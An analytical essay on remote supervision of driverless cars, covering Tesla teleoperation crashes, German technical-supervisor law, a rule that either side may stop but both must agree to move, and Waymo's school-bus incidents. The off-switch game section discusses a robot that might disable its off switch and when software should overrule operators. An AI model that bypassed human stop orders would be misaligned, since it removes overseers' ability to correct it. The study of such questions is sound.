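The two fastest crashes became public only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash accounts. In the first, the operator "gradually increased vehicle speed" and turned towards the left side of the street, according to the filing quoted in TechCrunch's *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators*. *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved* reports that the car's safety monitor had minor injuries. The second crash scraped a fender and a tire. The three later crashes damaged only property.

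Both of the faster crashes happened below the 10 mph limit that Tesla later described to Markey. Such a limit can keep injuries minor, but it doesn't prevent a car from driving onto a curb. Onboard protections also failed to prevent the contact with the fence or the barricade. The published accounts do not show whether automatic braking was off, was overridden by the operator's commands, or failed to react.

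Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is because crash reports leave out trips without one. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for remote interventions.

Tesla's robotaxis probably have a much higher crash rate per mile under remote control than under the ADS, though the comparison is rough. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of Tesla, reports 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025, 24 of them involving cars without a safety monitor. Three of the five crashes under remote control happened after Tesla began removing the monitors. If all three are among the 24, remote drivers were in control in one of every eight crashes without a monitor. Tesla says remote driving is rare and brief,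 so it can hardly account for an eighth of the distance driven.

That comparison puts the operators at a disadvantage because they take over only where the software has already failed, often in a tight space. A fairer comparison would be with an employee who walks up to the stranded car and drives it out, but Tesla has given Markey no figures for such recoveries.

Motorhead also reports that none of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote operator driving. Both companies say their remote staff do not drive, so this is expected and gives little evidence of how safely a remote driver can work.

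The filings don't make clear who was driving. According to Motorhead, Tesla reported its ADS as "verified engaged" in all five crashes, and in two of them did not list a remote operator in the driver field. If a person is to take full responsibility during a takeover, the vehicle's records need to show exactly when the takeover began and ended.

### Awareness, the link and intruders

The crashes partly support the objection that remote drivers do not know enough about the car's surroundings. An operator who joins after a car has stopped has to reconstruct the scene from cameras and cannot feel a slope or a wheel touching a curb. In Dallas and in the Austin alley, the cars were moving at 1 mph or less, so the operators probably misjudged the clearance rather than reacting too slowly. The Houston case is less clear, because Tesla describes the stump as hidden and a driver in the seat might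 have hit it too.

Poor awareness is a particular problem when remote driving is a last resort, because freeing a stranded car often means manoeuvring close to other objects. Operators would have more context if they watched every car continuously, but Koopman notes that people who supervise automation through long quiet periods become complacent and react more slowly when it goes wrong.

Remote driving also depends on the connection far more than remote advice does. An adviser sends separate instructions, which the ADS can carry out even if the connection then drops. A remote driver must send commands continuously, and if they stop, the car must either halt or return control to software that has already failed there. At low speed, halting immediately is usually better, unless the car is on a railway line.

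Delay matters even when the connection holds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and reports that Tesla disclosed neither its average nor its worst delay. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which adds to its stopping distance. This is a good reason to set a low speed limit, but not to ban slow recovery from a standstill, because the operator can move the car a short way and look again.

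Security is the hardest objection to answer with a speed limit alone, because an intruder could use the same channel as the operator. Tesla relies on encrypted links and hardware-based login, and it applies the 10 mph cap to whoever is driving remotely. If the vehicle itself enforces the cap, someone with a stolen login should not be able to exceed it, though they could still drive into a pedestrian or block a junction. An intruder who altered the onboard software might also remove the cap. Aurora avoids the risk by ruling out remote driving, but if one of its trucks stops where it should not and cannot find a safe way out, someone has to travel to the truck and retrieve it.

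## The view that either side may stop the car but both must agree to move it

Under an asymmetric rule, either the remote operator or the ADS can stop the vehicle alone, but both must agree before it sets off again or attempts an unusual manoeuvre. If they disagree, the vehicle stands still. The rule gives the operator a stop authority that most of the companies in Senator Markey's inquiry do not mention, while the ADS keeps its veto over instructions to move.

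Once an operator releases the vehicle, it drives unwatched and needs no further approval until one side stops it. Both sides must agree again after the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, or when the only way forward is a manoeuvre the software may not make by itself, such as crossing a solid line.

The argument for this rule is that a needless stop usually causes a delay, whereas a wrong movement can injure someone. Disagreement should therefore normally end in a stop, although stopping can itself be dangerous in some places, such as level crossings.

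### What German law requires

The fullest statement of the rule is in German law. In 2021 Germany added provisions on driverless vehicles to its Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909, as amended up to May 2026). Section 1d creates the role of technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and can clear it to perform manoeuvres.

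The German government explained the supervisor's role in notes that the Bundestag, the country's parliament, printed with the bill. In 2018, a United Nations road safety forum had recommended allowing driverless vehicles if at least one person, inside or outside the vehicle, can deactivate them. The supervisor must be an individual because the government feared that an institution's internal organisation might interfere with the supervisor's duties.

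Section 1e lets the supervisor, or anyone riding in the vehicle, deactivate it at any time. The vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The Act does not make this depend on the software's agreement. The vehicle must also stop on its own initiative when:

- it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule;
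- it reaches the limits of its system or its approved area, or a fault impairs its automated driving;
- the radio link breaks, or someone gains unauthorised access to it;
- the supervisor has specified a manoeuvre that would endanger other road users or bystanders.

When the ADS cannot proceed on its own, either side may propose a manoeuvre, but both must accept it before the vehicle carries it out. If the vehicle has stopped because a traffic rule blocks its way, it proposes manoeuvres and sends the supervisor data about the scene, and the supervisor decides whether to approve one. In other situations that the ADS cannot manage, the supervisor may specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle checks and then carries out itself.

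The supervisor and the vehicle apply different tests. Under section 1f, the supervisor releases a manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic safety. The vehicle is required to refuse only manoeuvres that would endanger people. It need not refuse one that would only scrape an empty parked car, although a manufacturer can program it to do so.

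The supervisor may deactivate the vehicle at any time, but section 1f requires the supervisor to do so only when the vehicle signals the need. According to the government's notes, the supervisor does not have to watch constantly and may look after several vehicles. In the earlier example of a fire hose across a junction, a supervisor who noticed the hose could stop the car, but the law does not require anyone to be watching. The asymmetric rule determines whose decision prevails in a disagreement, but it does little when the vehicle misinterprets a scene and nobody is watching.

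Germany tries to make the human approval meaningful by setting standards for the people involved. The accompanying ordinance, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), requires a supervisor to hold an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification, a driving licence and a certificate of training from the manufacturer. Supervisors may use assistants with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The assistants must retrain every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

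### The rule as a working procedure

In the state diagram by Wolf and colleagues, agreement takes two separate steps. The operator first activates the ADS, which calculates a starting path and then waits. The vehicle sets off only if the ADS has found a valid path and the operator gives a second command. The operator should give that command only if the reason for the stop no longer applies.

After the release, either side can still stop the vehicle, and the operator can keep watching until satisfied that the vehicle is handling the situation. If the ADS triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre when nobody is watching, it automatically sends a request for an operator to connect.

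Wolf and colleagues had to delete only the remote driving route to fit the diagram to German law, which prohibited remote driving at the time. Germany has since issued a separate ordinance on remote driving, but it does not change what a technical supervisor may do under sections 1d to 1f.

The same asymmetry can work when the operator has a larger role. Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer (2024), in *Trajectory Guidance*, describe a system in which the operator plans the vehicle's whole path and takes responsibility for its safety:

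1. The operator clicks a series of waypoints, and the software joins them into a smooth path with a speed for each point.
2. The vehicle checks that the data are intact, that it can physically follow the path and that the path is safe. If the path fails, the operator must draw another.
3. The operator looks at the scene again and approves or rejects the checked path.
4. The vehicle follows the path while the operator watches, and stops at the end of it.

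The third step is useful because the operator judges the situation again just before the vehicle moves, and traffic may have changed since they drew the path. Under the companies' advice-only designs, the onboard check comes last, and the operator's judgement may be several seconds old by then.

During the fourth step, the operator can press an emergency stop button, and the vehicle stops by itself if it loses the connection or detects a collision risk. In either case, it waits for a new path or the end of the session and doesn't resume the old path, even if the danger seems to have passed.

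Majstorovic and colleagues tried the system on a test track in Aldenhoven with passengers on board. One experienced operator took a prototype taxi around a staged construction site 14 times, seven times with a steering wheel and pedals and seven times by drawing paths. The goal was about 60 metres away, and the drawn paths needed six or seven waypoints. Every run succeeded, and the taxi stayed further from the obstacles when the operator drew paths.

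Nobody triggered an emergency stop in those runs. In earlier development tests, the vehicle responded about 70 milliseconds after the operator pressed the button, and it used an 80-millisecond threshold to detect a lost connection. Speed was limited to 5 km/h, at which a car covers about 10 centimetres in 70 milliseconds, and the track had its own private mobile network. The tests show that engineers can build a stop with two triggers, but not how often the two sides would disagree on a public road or whether such a short threshold would cause needless stops on an ordinary network.

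### What happens in each conflict

The three views produce different outcomes in the four kinds of conflict described earlier:

| Conflict | Onboard system has the last word | Remote person can take over | Either may stop, both must agree to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator clears the car, but the ADS detects an obstacle | The car stays stopped | The operator can drive past the supposed obstacle | The car stays stopped |
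| The operator orders a stop, but the ADS would continue | The ADS decides whether to comply | The car stops | The car stops |
| The operator gives a wrong answer and the ADS accepts it | The car moves | The car moves, but an operator who is driving can brake | The car moves, but either side can stop it on noticing the mistake |
| The link fails during a manoeuvre | The ADS decides whether to finish or stop | The car halts or returns control to the ADS | The ADS stops the car, which waits for the link and a new release |

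The second row contains the rule's clearest advantage over onboard authority. A software error can no longer cancel an order to stop.

The first row shows its main drawback. If the obstacle is a flat sheet of cardboard, the operator is right but the car is still stranded. A remote driver could solve the problem in seconds, whereas under the asymmetric rule somebody else has to break the deadlock.

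Annex 1 of the German ordinance allows a person standing within 6 metres of the vehicle to drive it manually by remote control at walking pace. Driving it any faster requires a seat inside. German law on technical supervision therefore lets a human overrule a mistaken ADS, but only if that person can see the vehicle directly. This avoids most of the problems of delay and poor awareness that affected Tesla's remote drivers, but a crew has to travel to the vehicle.

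The rule helps least in the third row. When the Waymo car in Austin accepted an agent's wrong answer about a school bus, both sides had agreed to the movement, so requiring agreement would not have prevented it. The power to stop would have helped only if either side had noticed the mistake while the car was passing the bus.

### What a second check gains and costs

Some simple arithmetic shows what the rule is meant to achieve. The rates here are illustrative, since no company publishes real ones. Suppose that operators wrongly approve 1% of movements, and that the onboard check misses 10% of those. The share of movements that go wrong is then

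0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

In 100,000 cases, operators would wrongly approve 1,000 movements and the vehicle would carry out 100 of them.

The 10% figure has to be measured on movements that operators wrongly approve. If engineers measured it on dangerous movements in general, they would be assuming that the two sides' errors are independent, which is doubtful because the same confusing scene can mislead both. If the check missed half of the wrongly approved movements, 0.5% of movements would go wrong, and if it missed all of them, it would prevent no errors.

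Giving both sides the power to stop also adds their false alarms together. Suppose that operators call for a needless stop in 2% of cases and the software does so in 3%. If these errors are independent, the share of cases with at least one needless stop is

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 0.0494, or about 4.9%.

The result depends less on the assumption that the operator's and the software's needless stops are independent. It would be 3% if every needless stop by the operator coincided with one by the software, and 5% if none did.

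On these figures, the onboard check prevents 900 wrong movements in 100,000 cases and adds 2,940 needless stops, compared with letting the operator decide alone. The check is therefore worthwhile if a wrong movement does more than roughly 3.3 times as much harm as a needless stop. Few people would dispute that this is true on a quiet street, where a wrong movement may hit a pedestrian and a stop delays a passenger. The check is harder to justify when stops are more dangerous or when it catches fewer of the operator's mistakes.

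Records required by German law could eventually provide real rates. Section 1g of the Road Traffic Act requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of released manoeuvres, the commands sent to the vehicle from outside, and measurements of the connection such as its delay. The keeper must save these data whenever the supervisor intervenes and after conflicts such as crashes and near misses. The list has no separate entry for refused instructions, but a regulator could probably identify them by comparing the commands with the vehicle's movements.

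### The off-switch game

A piece of theory about robots in general offers a more formal reason for software to accept a stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first, and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch.
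- It can switch itself off.
- It can propose the action and wait, in which case the human either switches it off or lets it proceed.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a game in which a robot's action is worth some amount U to a human, and switching the robot off is worth zero. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

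If the human always chooses correctly, waiting gives the human U when U is positive and zero when it is negative. The expected value of waiting is therefore E[max(U, 0)]. Acting at once gives E[U], and switching off gives zero. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than either U or zero,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

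Suppose a vehicle's software estimates a 90% chance that a movement is worth +10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. Moving at once has an expected value of 9 − 2 = 7. Waiting for a perfect operator has an expected value of 9, because the operator blocks the movement whenever it would be worth −20.

Removing the robot's first option turns the game into the asymmetric rule. Either the robot or the human can switch the robot off, and the action happens only if the robot proposes it and the human lets it proceed.

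Real operators make mistakes. If the operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the movement is good or bad, the value of waiting in this example falls to

9(1 − e) − 2e = 9 − 11e.

This exceeds 7 as long as e is below about 18%, so an operator can be wrong fairly often and still be worth waiting for. *The Off-Switch Game* likewise assumes only a "somewhat rational human".

The same calculation can justify an onboard veto. Suppose the software estimates only a 10% chance that the movement is good, and the operator errs 10% of the time. Waiting for the operator is then worth 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9, which is worse than staying switched off. When the software has strong evidence of danger, it should refuse to move even if a fairly reliable operator would approve.

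In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that when a person's orders are imperfect, a robot that acts on what it infers the person wants can do better than one that obeys every order literally. But the robot loses this advantage if its model of the person's preferences is wrong, and they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

For vehicles, this means that a car that obeys every stop order will sometimes stop when it should have kept going. Software that could reliably identify the mistaken orders would do better to ignore them, but it would have to identify them with the same sensors and models that may have caused the operator to order the stop.

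The off-switch game also has two limits when applied to road vehicles. It assigns a value of zero to being switched off, although a car that stops in a live lane can cause a crash. It also makes the robot's incentive to wait for a human decision depend on the robot's uncertainty. If the software is nearly certain that a junction is clear, its calculation gives it almost no reason to accept a stop, even if a fire hose is lying there, which is when the operator's order is most valuable. Designers should therefore make obeying a stop order a fixed rule, as German law does, rather than let the ADS calculate each time whether obeying is worthwhile.

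### Which kind of stop, and who ends it

"Stop" covers several actions with very different risks. A moving vehicle can brake hard in its lane, slow gently to a halt in its lane, or pull onto the shoulder and halt there. A stationary vehicle can stay stopped. A rule that allows either side to stop the vehicle is incomplete unless it specifies who chooses among these actions.

Under sections 1d to 1f of the German Act, the supervisor decides that the vehicle must stop, and the vehicle largely determines where by finding the safest possible place. According to the government's notes in the Bundestag paper, the vehicle should normally take the next opportunity to stop rather than brake hard, though its response depends partly on how severe the fault is. If a defect forces the stop, the ordinance allows the vehicle, once it has braked to walking pace, to continue only at that speed with its hazard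 lights on.

This is sensible when the vehicle stops because of a fault or a lost connection. A truck that loses its connection halfway around a fallen tree could move out of the oncoming lane before it stops. The onboard system has current data about the traffic behind and beside the vehicle, which an operator may not have studied.

Letting the ADS choose where to stop works less well when the operator has seen a danger that the ADS has missed. If a fire hose lies 30 metres ahead and the nearest shoulder is 80 metres ahead, a vehicle that has classified the road as clear may drive over the hose to reach the shoulder. The operator therefore needs to be able to send more than a command to stop. For example, the operator could mark a line that the vehicle must not cross and let the ADS choose the gentlest way to stop before it.

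An emergency stop that overrides the ADS would take the choice away from the vehicle. Wolf and colleagues see a need for one only if the minimal risk manoeuvre is not always safe. Majstorovic and colleagues built a less drastic alternative, in which the vehicle calculates a new stopping manoeuvre at every time step for its current position and speed. When the operator presses the button, the vehicle carries out a manoeuvre it has already prepared, so the operator gets a prompt stop without having to judge how hard to brake.

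A pull-over complicates the rule because it both stops the car and moves it. A rule that lets the ADS choose any kind of stop would have allowed the Cruise robotaxi to pull over with a pedestrian trapped underneath. To prevent this, designers would have to require a human to release the car after it halts for a collision, even for a short move to the curb. The German ordinance partly addresses this by listing, among possible safety measures, a means for emergency crews to immobilise a vehicle after a crash so that it cannot move by itself.

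German law requires human consent most clearly for ending a stop. Before releasing a vehicle from a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If the cause was a defect, someone has to drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. If the stationary vehicle endangers traffic, the operator's side must have it removed immediately and can investigate afterwards from the stored data.

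For vehicles without conventional controls, such as driverless shuttles, the ordinance explicitly allows only the supervisor to initiate the end of a minimal risk condition. A car with a steering wheel and pedals may have more freedom to restart, although the supervisor's duty to investigate suggests otherwise.

Requiring a remote agent to release every stopped car would create a heavy workload after a citywide disruption. If a power failure stopped 700 Waymo cars and each investigation took five minutes, the company's roughly 70 agents would need 50 minutes to release them all, even if they had no other work. Wolf and colleagues expect that future vehicles may resolve some minimal risk conditions by themselves.

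A reasonable compromise would make the release depend on why the car stopped. If its connection dropped for two seconds, it could resume when the connection returns, but it should wait for a person to release it if an operator ordered the stop, the car hit something, or its own systems failed. Otherwise the ADS could obey a stop order and then cancel it a moment later.

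## Whether the onboard check catches a wrong human answer

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car was heading east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, in daylight and clear weather. On the other side of the undivided road, a school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB.

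Three other cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?", and before anyone answered, a fourth car drove past in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and none of the vehicles crashed.

The NTSB's preliminary report of March 3, 2026, assigns no cause. It does not establish what the agent could see, why the agent answered "No", or whether the car's software compared the answer with its own sensor data. If the software did check the answer, the check did not stop the car.

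### The earlier recall and the open investigations

Waymo's cars had already passed school buses without anyone telling them to. NHTSA opened an evaluation on October 17, 2025, after a car in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off. NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

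In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated August 20 had changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on to clear the way because the software determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Between November 5 and 17, Waymo updated every affected car so that clearing the way no longer took precedence over waiting for the bus.

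The car on East Oltorf Street passed the school bus eight weeks after that update. In the recalled behaviour, the software decided on its own to move off, but this car moved off after a person answered its question. An update that makes a car wait for active school buses may not help if an operator tells the car there is no active school bus.

NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that it could take 12 to 14 months, so the final report may not appear until early 2027. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a separate query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update worked and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the update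 was complete. Published accounts don't show how many of them involved a remote agent.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but some violations don't lead to citations. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, while the Atlanta reports depended on people who happened to see a violation.

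### Why the check may be weakest on the question the car asked

All seven companies told Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but it can do so only if it has some evidence that the advice is wrong. A car that requests help because its own evidence is inconclusive has little basis for rejecting the reply.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus has active signals at 60%, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

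odds after a "No" = odds before × (0.02 / 0.98).

The odds here are the chance that the signals are active divided by the chance that they are not. They fall from 1.5 to about 0.03, which is a 3% chance of active signals. The result depends heavily on how sure the software was beforehand:

| Software's estimate before the answer | Estimate after a "No" |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |
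| 99.9% | 95% |

A car with 99% confidence in its own assessment would still calculate that the agent was probably wrong, and could refuse to move. But with confidence that high, it would have had little reason to request assistance in the first place.

The 2% error rate is an average over easy and difficult scenes. If agents are wrong 20% of the time in the scenes that confuse the software, and the car's initial estimate of the chance of active signals was 60%, the chance after a "No" is 27%. Software using the 2% average would calculate 3%, so the onboard check would be overconfident in the scenes where it is most needed.

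There is good reason to expect the remote agent and the onboard software to make mistakes in the same scenes. On East Oltorf Street, four drivers had passed the bus by the time the agent answered, and an agent could easily have taken this as a sign that the signals were off. The recalled software had mispredicted what other road users meant to do, so traffic around a school bus can mislead software too. Nobody has shown that the traffic misled either the agent or the software on January 12.

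Waymo's cars have also misjudged human signals on their own. In November 2026 the company recalled its software to improve how cars respond to people directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. The article mentions no remote agent. If software struggles with scenes like this when driving alone, it is a poor check on a remote operator's answers about them.

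Training could make the onboard software's errors more like those of the remote agents. Motional told Markey that path plans reviewed by its agents can become training data for its software. This should reduce the number of requests for assistance, but if agents miss a mistake in review, the software may learn it and later fail to flag it when an agent repeats it.

Waymo's account of its requests only partly supports the concern. The software resolves most requests before an agent answers, so those that agents do answer are likely to include the hardest ones, where the software's own assessment is least useful as a check. But according to Waymo's letter to Markey, some requests come from cars that could confidently proceed without help. In those cases, the software would have good grounds to reject a wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary report does not indicate how confident the car on East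 Oltorf Street was.

### What the absence of a collision shows

A defender of the onboard veto can reply that it is meant to prevent collisions, and that no collision occurred. Waymo says of the recalled behaviour that the cars' sensors and collision avoidance remained fully functional as they drove past the buses. In its letter to Markey, Waymo promises that the software will refuse unsafe path suggestions, but the agent's "No" was not a path suggestion. If a child had stepped into the road, the car might well have braked regardless of the agent's answer.

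This is a fair defence of the veto as a guard against hitting things the sensors have detected. The Austin case is not evidence that an agent could get a car to drive at a visible pedestrian.

The law makes drivers wait for a stopped school bus because a child may come out from in front of it, where neither a driver nor a sensor has a clear view. Collision avoidance can react only once the child is detectable, and by then the car may be too close. Claims Journal reported a case, documented by the Austin school district, in which a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The report does not link the case to a remote agent, but the case shows how little room for error there can be.

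Waymo also argues that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. It told CBS News that they handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, and that Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. But Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's violation record may be ten times worse than human drivers'. The comparison depends on how often each group meets a stopped bus, and Waymo has not published precise figures.

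Even if Waymo is right about the overall rate, that does not show that the onboard check catches wrong answers. A fleet could also have a good record because its agents rarely make mistakes or its cars rarely need to ask them for help.

### What makes a remote answer go wrong

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's licence or was looking at outdated images. Neither explanation seems likely. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, but this agent was in Michigan. The stop arms were still out when the car passed the bus, so a short transmission delay would not have changed the correct answer.

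The wording of the prompt is a more plausible contributor. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. An agent will answer "No" if they think the vehicle is not a school bus, or if they recognise the bus but think its lights are off. The software receives the same answer in both cases, so it cannot determine whether the agent is disputing the vehicle type or the signals. An agent can also easily answer without checking both.

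Agents usually join after the important events have happened. Waymo's agents can rewind the video, but this takes time, and Waymo measures their performance by both correctness and handling time. Motional also records how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Quick answers matter because a waiting car may be blocking traffic. But an agent who looks twice at a school bus will score worse on speed, and the extra care will improve the accuracy score only if somebody later checks the answer.

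A Waymo agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and needs remedial training before returning to live work. But Waymo samples events to find material for monthly coaching, so it could miss a wrong answer that caused no harm. In Austin, the school bus's own cameras recorded the violation.

Another risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without examining it properly. It does not obviously explain the Austin answer, because the prompt raised the possibility of active signals and the agent rejected it. It is a greater concern when a car proposes a manoeuvre for the agent to approve, as May Mobility's and Motional's cars do, because the agent then starts from the software's interpretation and has to find a reason to disagree.

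Long shifts may make all of this worse. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. Those at May Mobility work shorter days and take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the companies' letters gives error rates by hour of shift, so readers can't compare how well these arrangements work.

### How many vehicles each agent supports

In February 2026 Waymo had roughly 70 agents on duty, each supporting about 43 vehicles. The fleet has grown since then. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would support about 64 vehicles, and restoring the February ratio would take about 105 agents. Waymo may have hired more agents since February.

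These ratios are a weaker measure of workload than they seem, because agents respond to requests and do not watch the cars. Workload depends on how often requests come in and how long each takes to answer. In February, Waymo's fleet drove about 4 million miles a week, or an average of 24,000 miles an hour. If its cars needed an answer every 100 miles and each answer took 30 seconds, an agent would handle between three and four requests an hour and be busy for less than two minutes of that hour. At one request every 10 miles, the agent would be busy for about 17 minutes an hour.

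These rates are guesses, since Waymo treats the real figures as a trade secret. At these rates, 43 vehicles per agent could be comfortable on an ordinary day. The danger is an event that makes many cars request help at once, such as the power failure of December 2025. Agents would then face a queue of difficult questions with less time for each.

Agents' error rate also depends on the mix of requests. According to Motional's letter, about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 helped a car get past an unusual static obstacle. That share has fallen to about 6%, because the software now handles most of these cases itself. Agents may therefore get fewer requests but a larger proportion of difficult ones, in which case an error rate measured on the old mix would understate how often they make mistakes.

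### An experiment on giving commands

Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, studied how experienced operators understand an interface for guiding a car with commands such as "Bypass from Left". They built a prototype of 175 linked screens covering three situations: police blocking a road, a busy junction, and an obstacle. Fourteen people took part by video call, in sessions that averaged 90 minutes. Twelve had extensive experience operating uncrewed ground vehicles, many of them in the army, and two had helped develop remote operation systems. The participants solved each situation with several commands and explained their thinking aloud.

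Thirteen of the 14 thought guiding a car this way was realistic and desirable, though four of them said it depended on the situation. One estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten, and that the other three would still need manual driving.

The interface always displays a "control owner", which is the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver. Tener and Lanir considered this essential because people and software take turns determining the car's movements. But one participant thought the indicator showed control passing to the passenger. The categories also differ from Waymo's account, in which the software is in control throughout. An agent who believes the software is in control may expect it to catch a careless answer, while the software may treat that answer as final and not check it.

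Participants were also unsure what some commands would do. Several wanted a clearer version of "Progress Slowly", and one asked whether the car would move a fixed distance or creep forward and stop. Another distinguished commands that delegate a decision to the car from those that take effect immediately. The "No" in Austin blurred this distinction, because it looked like information but had the effect of permission to go.

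Six participants asked for a view all around the car, particularly to the rear, and others wanted to steer the cameras themselves. Several said the live video took most of their attention. An operator can therefore miss a useful warning on the interface.

The prototype suggests commands based on the software's diagnosis of the problem. Tener and Lanir assume that the software will usually identify why the car needs help, and they provide a full list of commands for when it does not. If the diagnosis is wrong, the suggested commands direct the operator towards the wrong problem, as a badly chosen yes/no question does.

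The study tests usability and acceptance. Participants clicked through prepared screens, so the study can't show how often operators give wrong answers to live requests, how errors rise with workload, or how often software would catch those errors. It is useful here because it shows that even experienced operators can misunderstand who is in control and what their commands will do.

### Ways to catch a wrong answer

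The simplest remedy is for a car that may be facing an active school bus to stay stopped unless it has strong evidence that the signals are off. The strength of evidence needed depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If wrongly passing an active bus is 100 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should move only when the chance of active signals is below about 1%. If agents are wrong 2% of the time, a single "No" brings the chance below that threshold only if the software's own estimate was already below about 33%. A car that started at 60% should keep waiting, because the answer reduces its estimate only to 3%.

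A car waiting behind a bus at a bus stop is usually delayed only briefly. If the car has mistaken a parked bus for one making a stop, it may wait for hours. A car that will not rely on a single human answer therefore needs another way to resolve the question.

A second agent could check the first agent's answer. If the two agents' errors were independent, a second "No" would reduce the 3% chance to about 0.06%. If the second agent repeated half of the first agent's mistakes, the chance would fall only to about 1.5%, still above the 1% limit. The second agent should therefore not see the first answer, and would ideally look at a different camera view or an earlier part of the recording. Waymo could limit the extra work by requiring a second opinion only when an answer would release a car from a stop that the law may require.

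The onboard check would be more useful if the car prompted the agent to report what kind of vehicle is ahead, whether its red lights are flashing, and whether a stop arm is out. If the agent reported no visible stop arm but the cameras had detected one, the software could identify that specific contradiction, highlight the object and prompt the agent again. Answering three questions takes longer than answering one, so a company that adopted this approach would also have to stop penalising agents for the extra seconds.

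Descriptions would not help if neither the agent nor the software had detected the stop arm, so the car should keep scanning after it receives an answer. An approval based on "no active signals" should lapse as soon as the software detects a flashing light or an extended arm, even if the car has begun to move.

The most promising combination is for the vehicle to ask the operator for a description, stay stopped if the description conflicts with the sensor data, and then bring in a second agent. This adds the extra delay only when there is real doubt. It also puts the burden of proof on the decision to move, because a mistake there can do the most harm.

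Some remedies do not depend on the onboard check. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars or used online bus-tracking software to keep them away from school buses. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, but Waymo refused. Pausing service for a few hours a day would have inconvenienced passengers, but it would have removed the risk while Waymo worked on a fix.

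### What data would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of wrong answers that the car rejects, counting only answers that would have set it moving. To calculate it, a company would need to record the software's estimate before each answer, the answer itself, and what the car did next. Someone who did not know the operator's answer would also have to judge from the recordings what the scene actually contained.

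NHTSA requested some of this material in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent almost six weeks before the East Oltorf Street incident. It asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance at school buses and the criteria by which either the software or an agent decides that a car may proceed. It also asked for the time of each request for help, video of the remote sessions, an explanation of the software's decisions, and the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

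The last of these would help settle the dispute over whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers. But the session videos cover only incidents in which a car may have broken the rules. If a car rejected a wrong answer and stayed where it was, there would be no incident to report. The videos can therefore show where the check failed but not where it worked, and the agency would need a sample of ordinary sessions to calculate how often the check catches a wrong answer.

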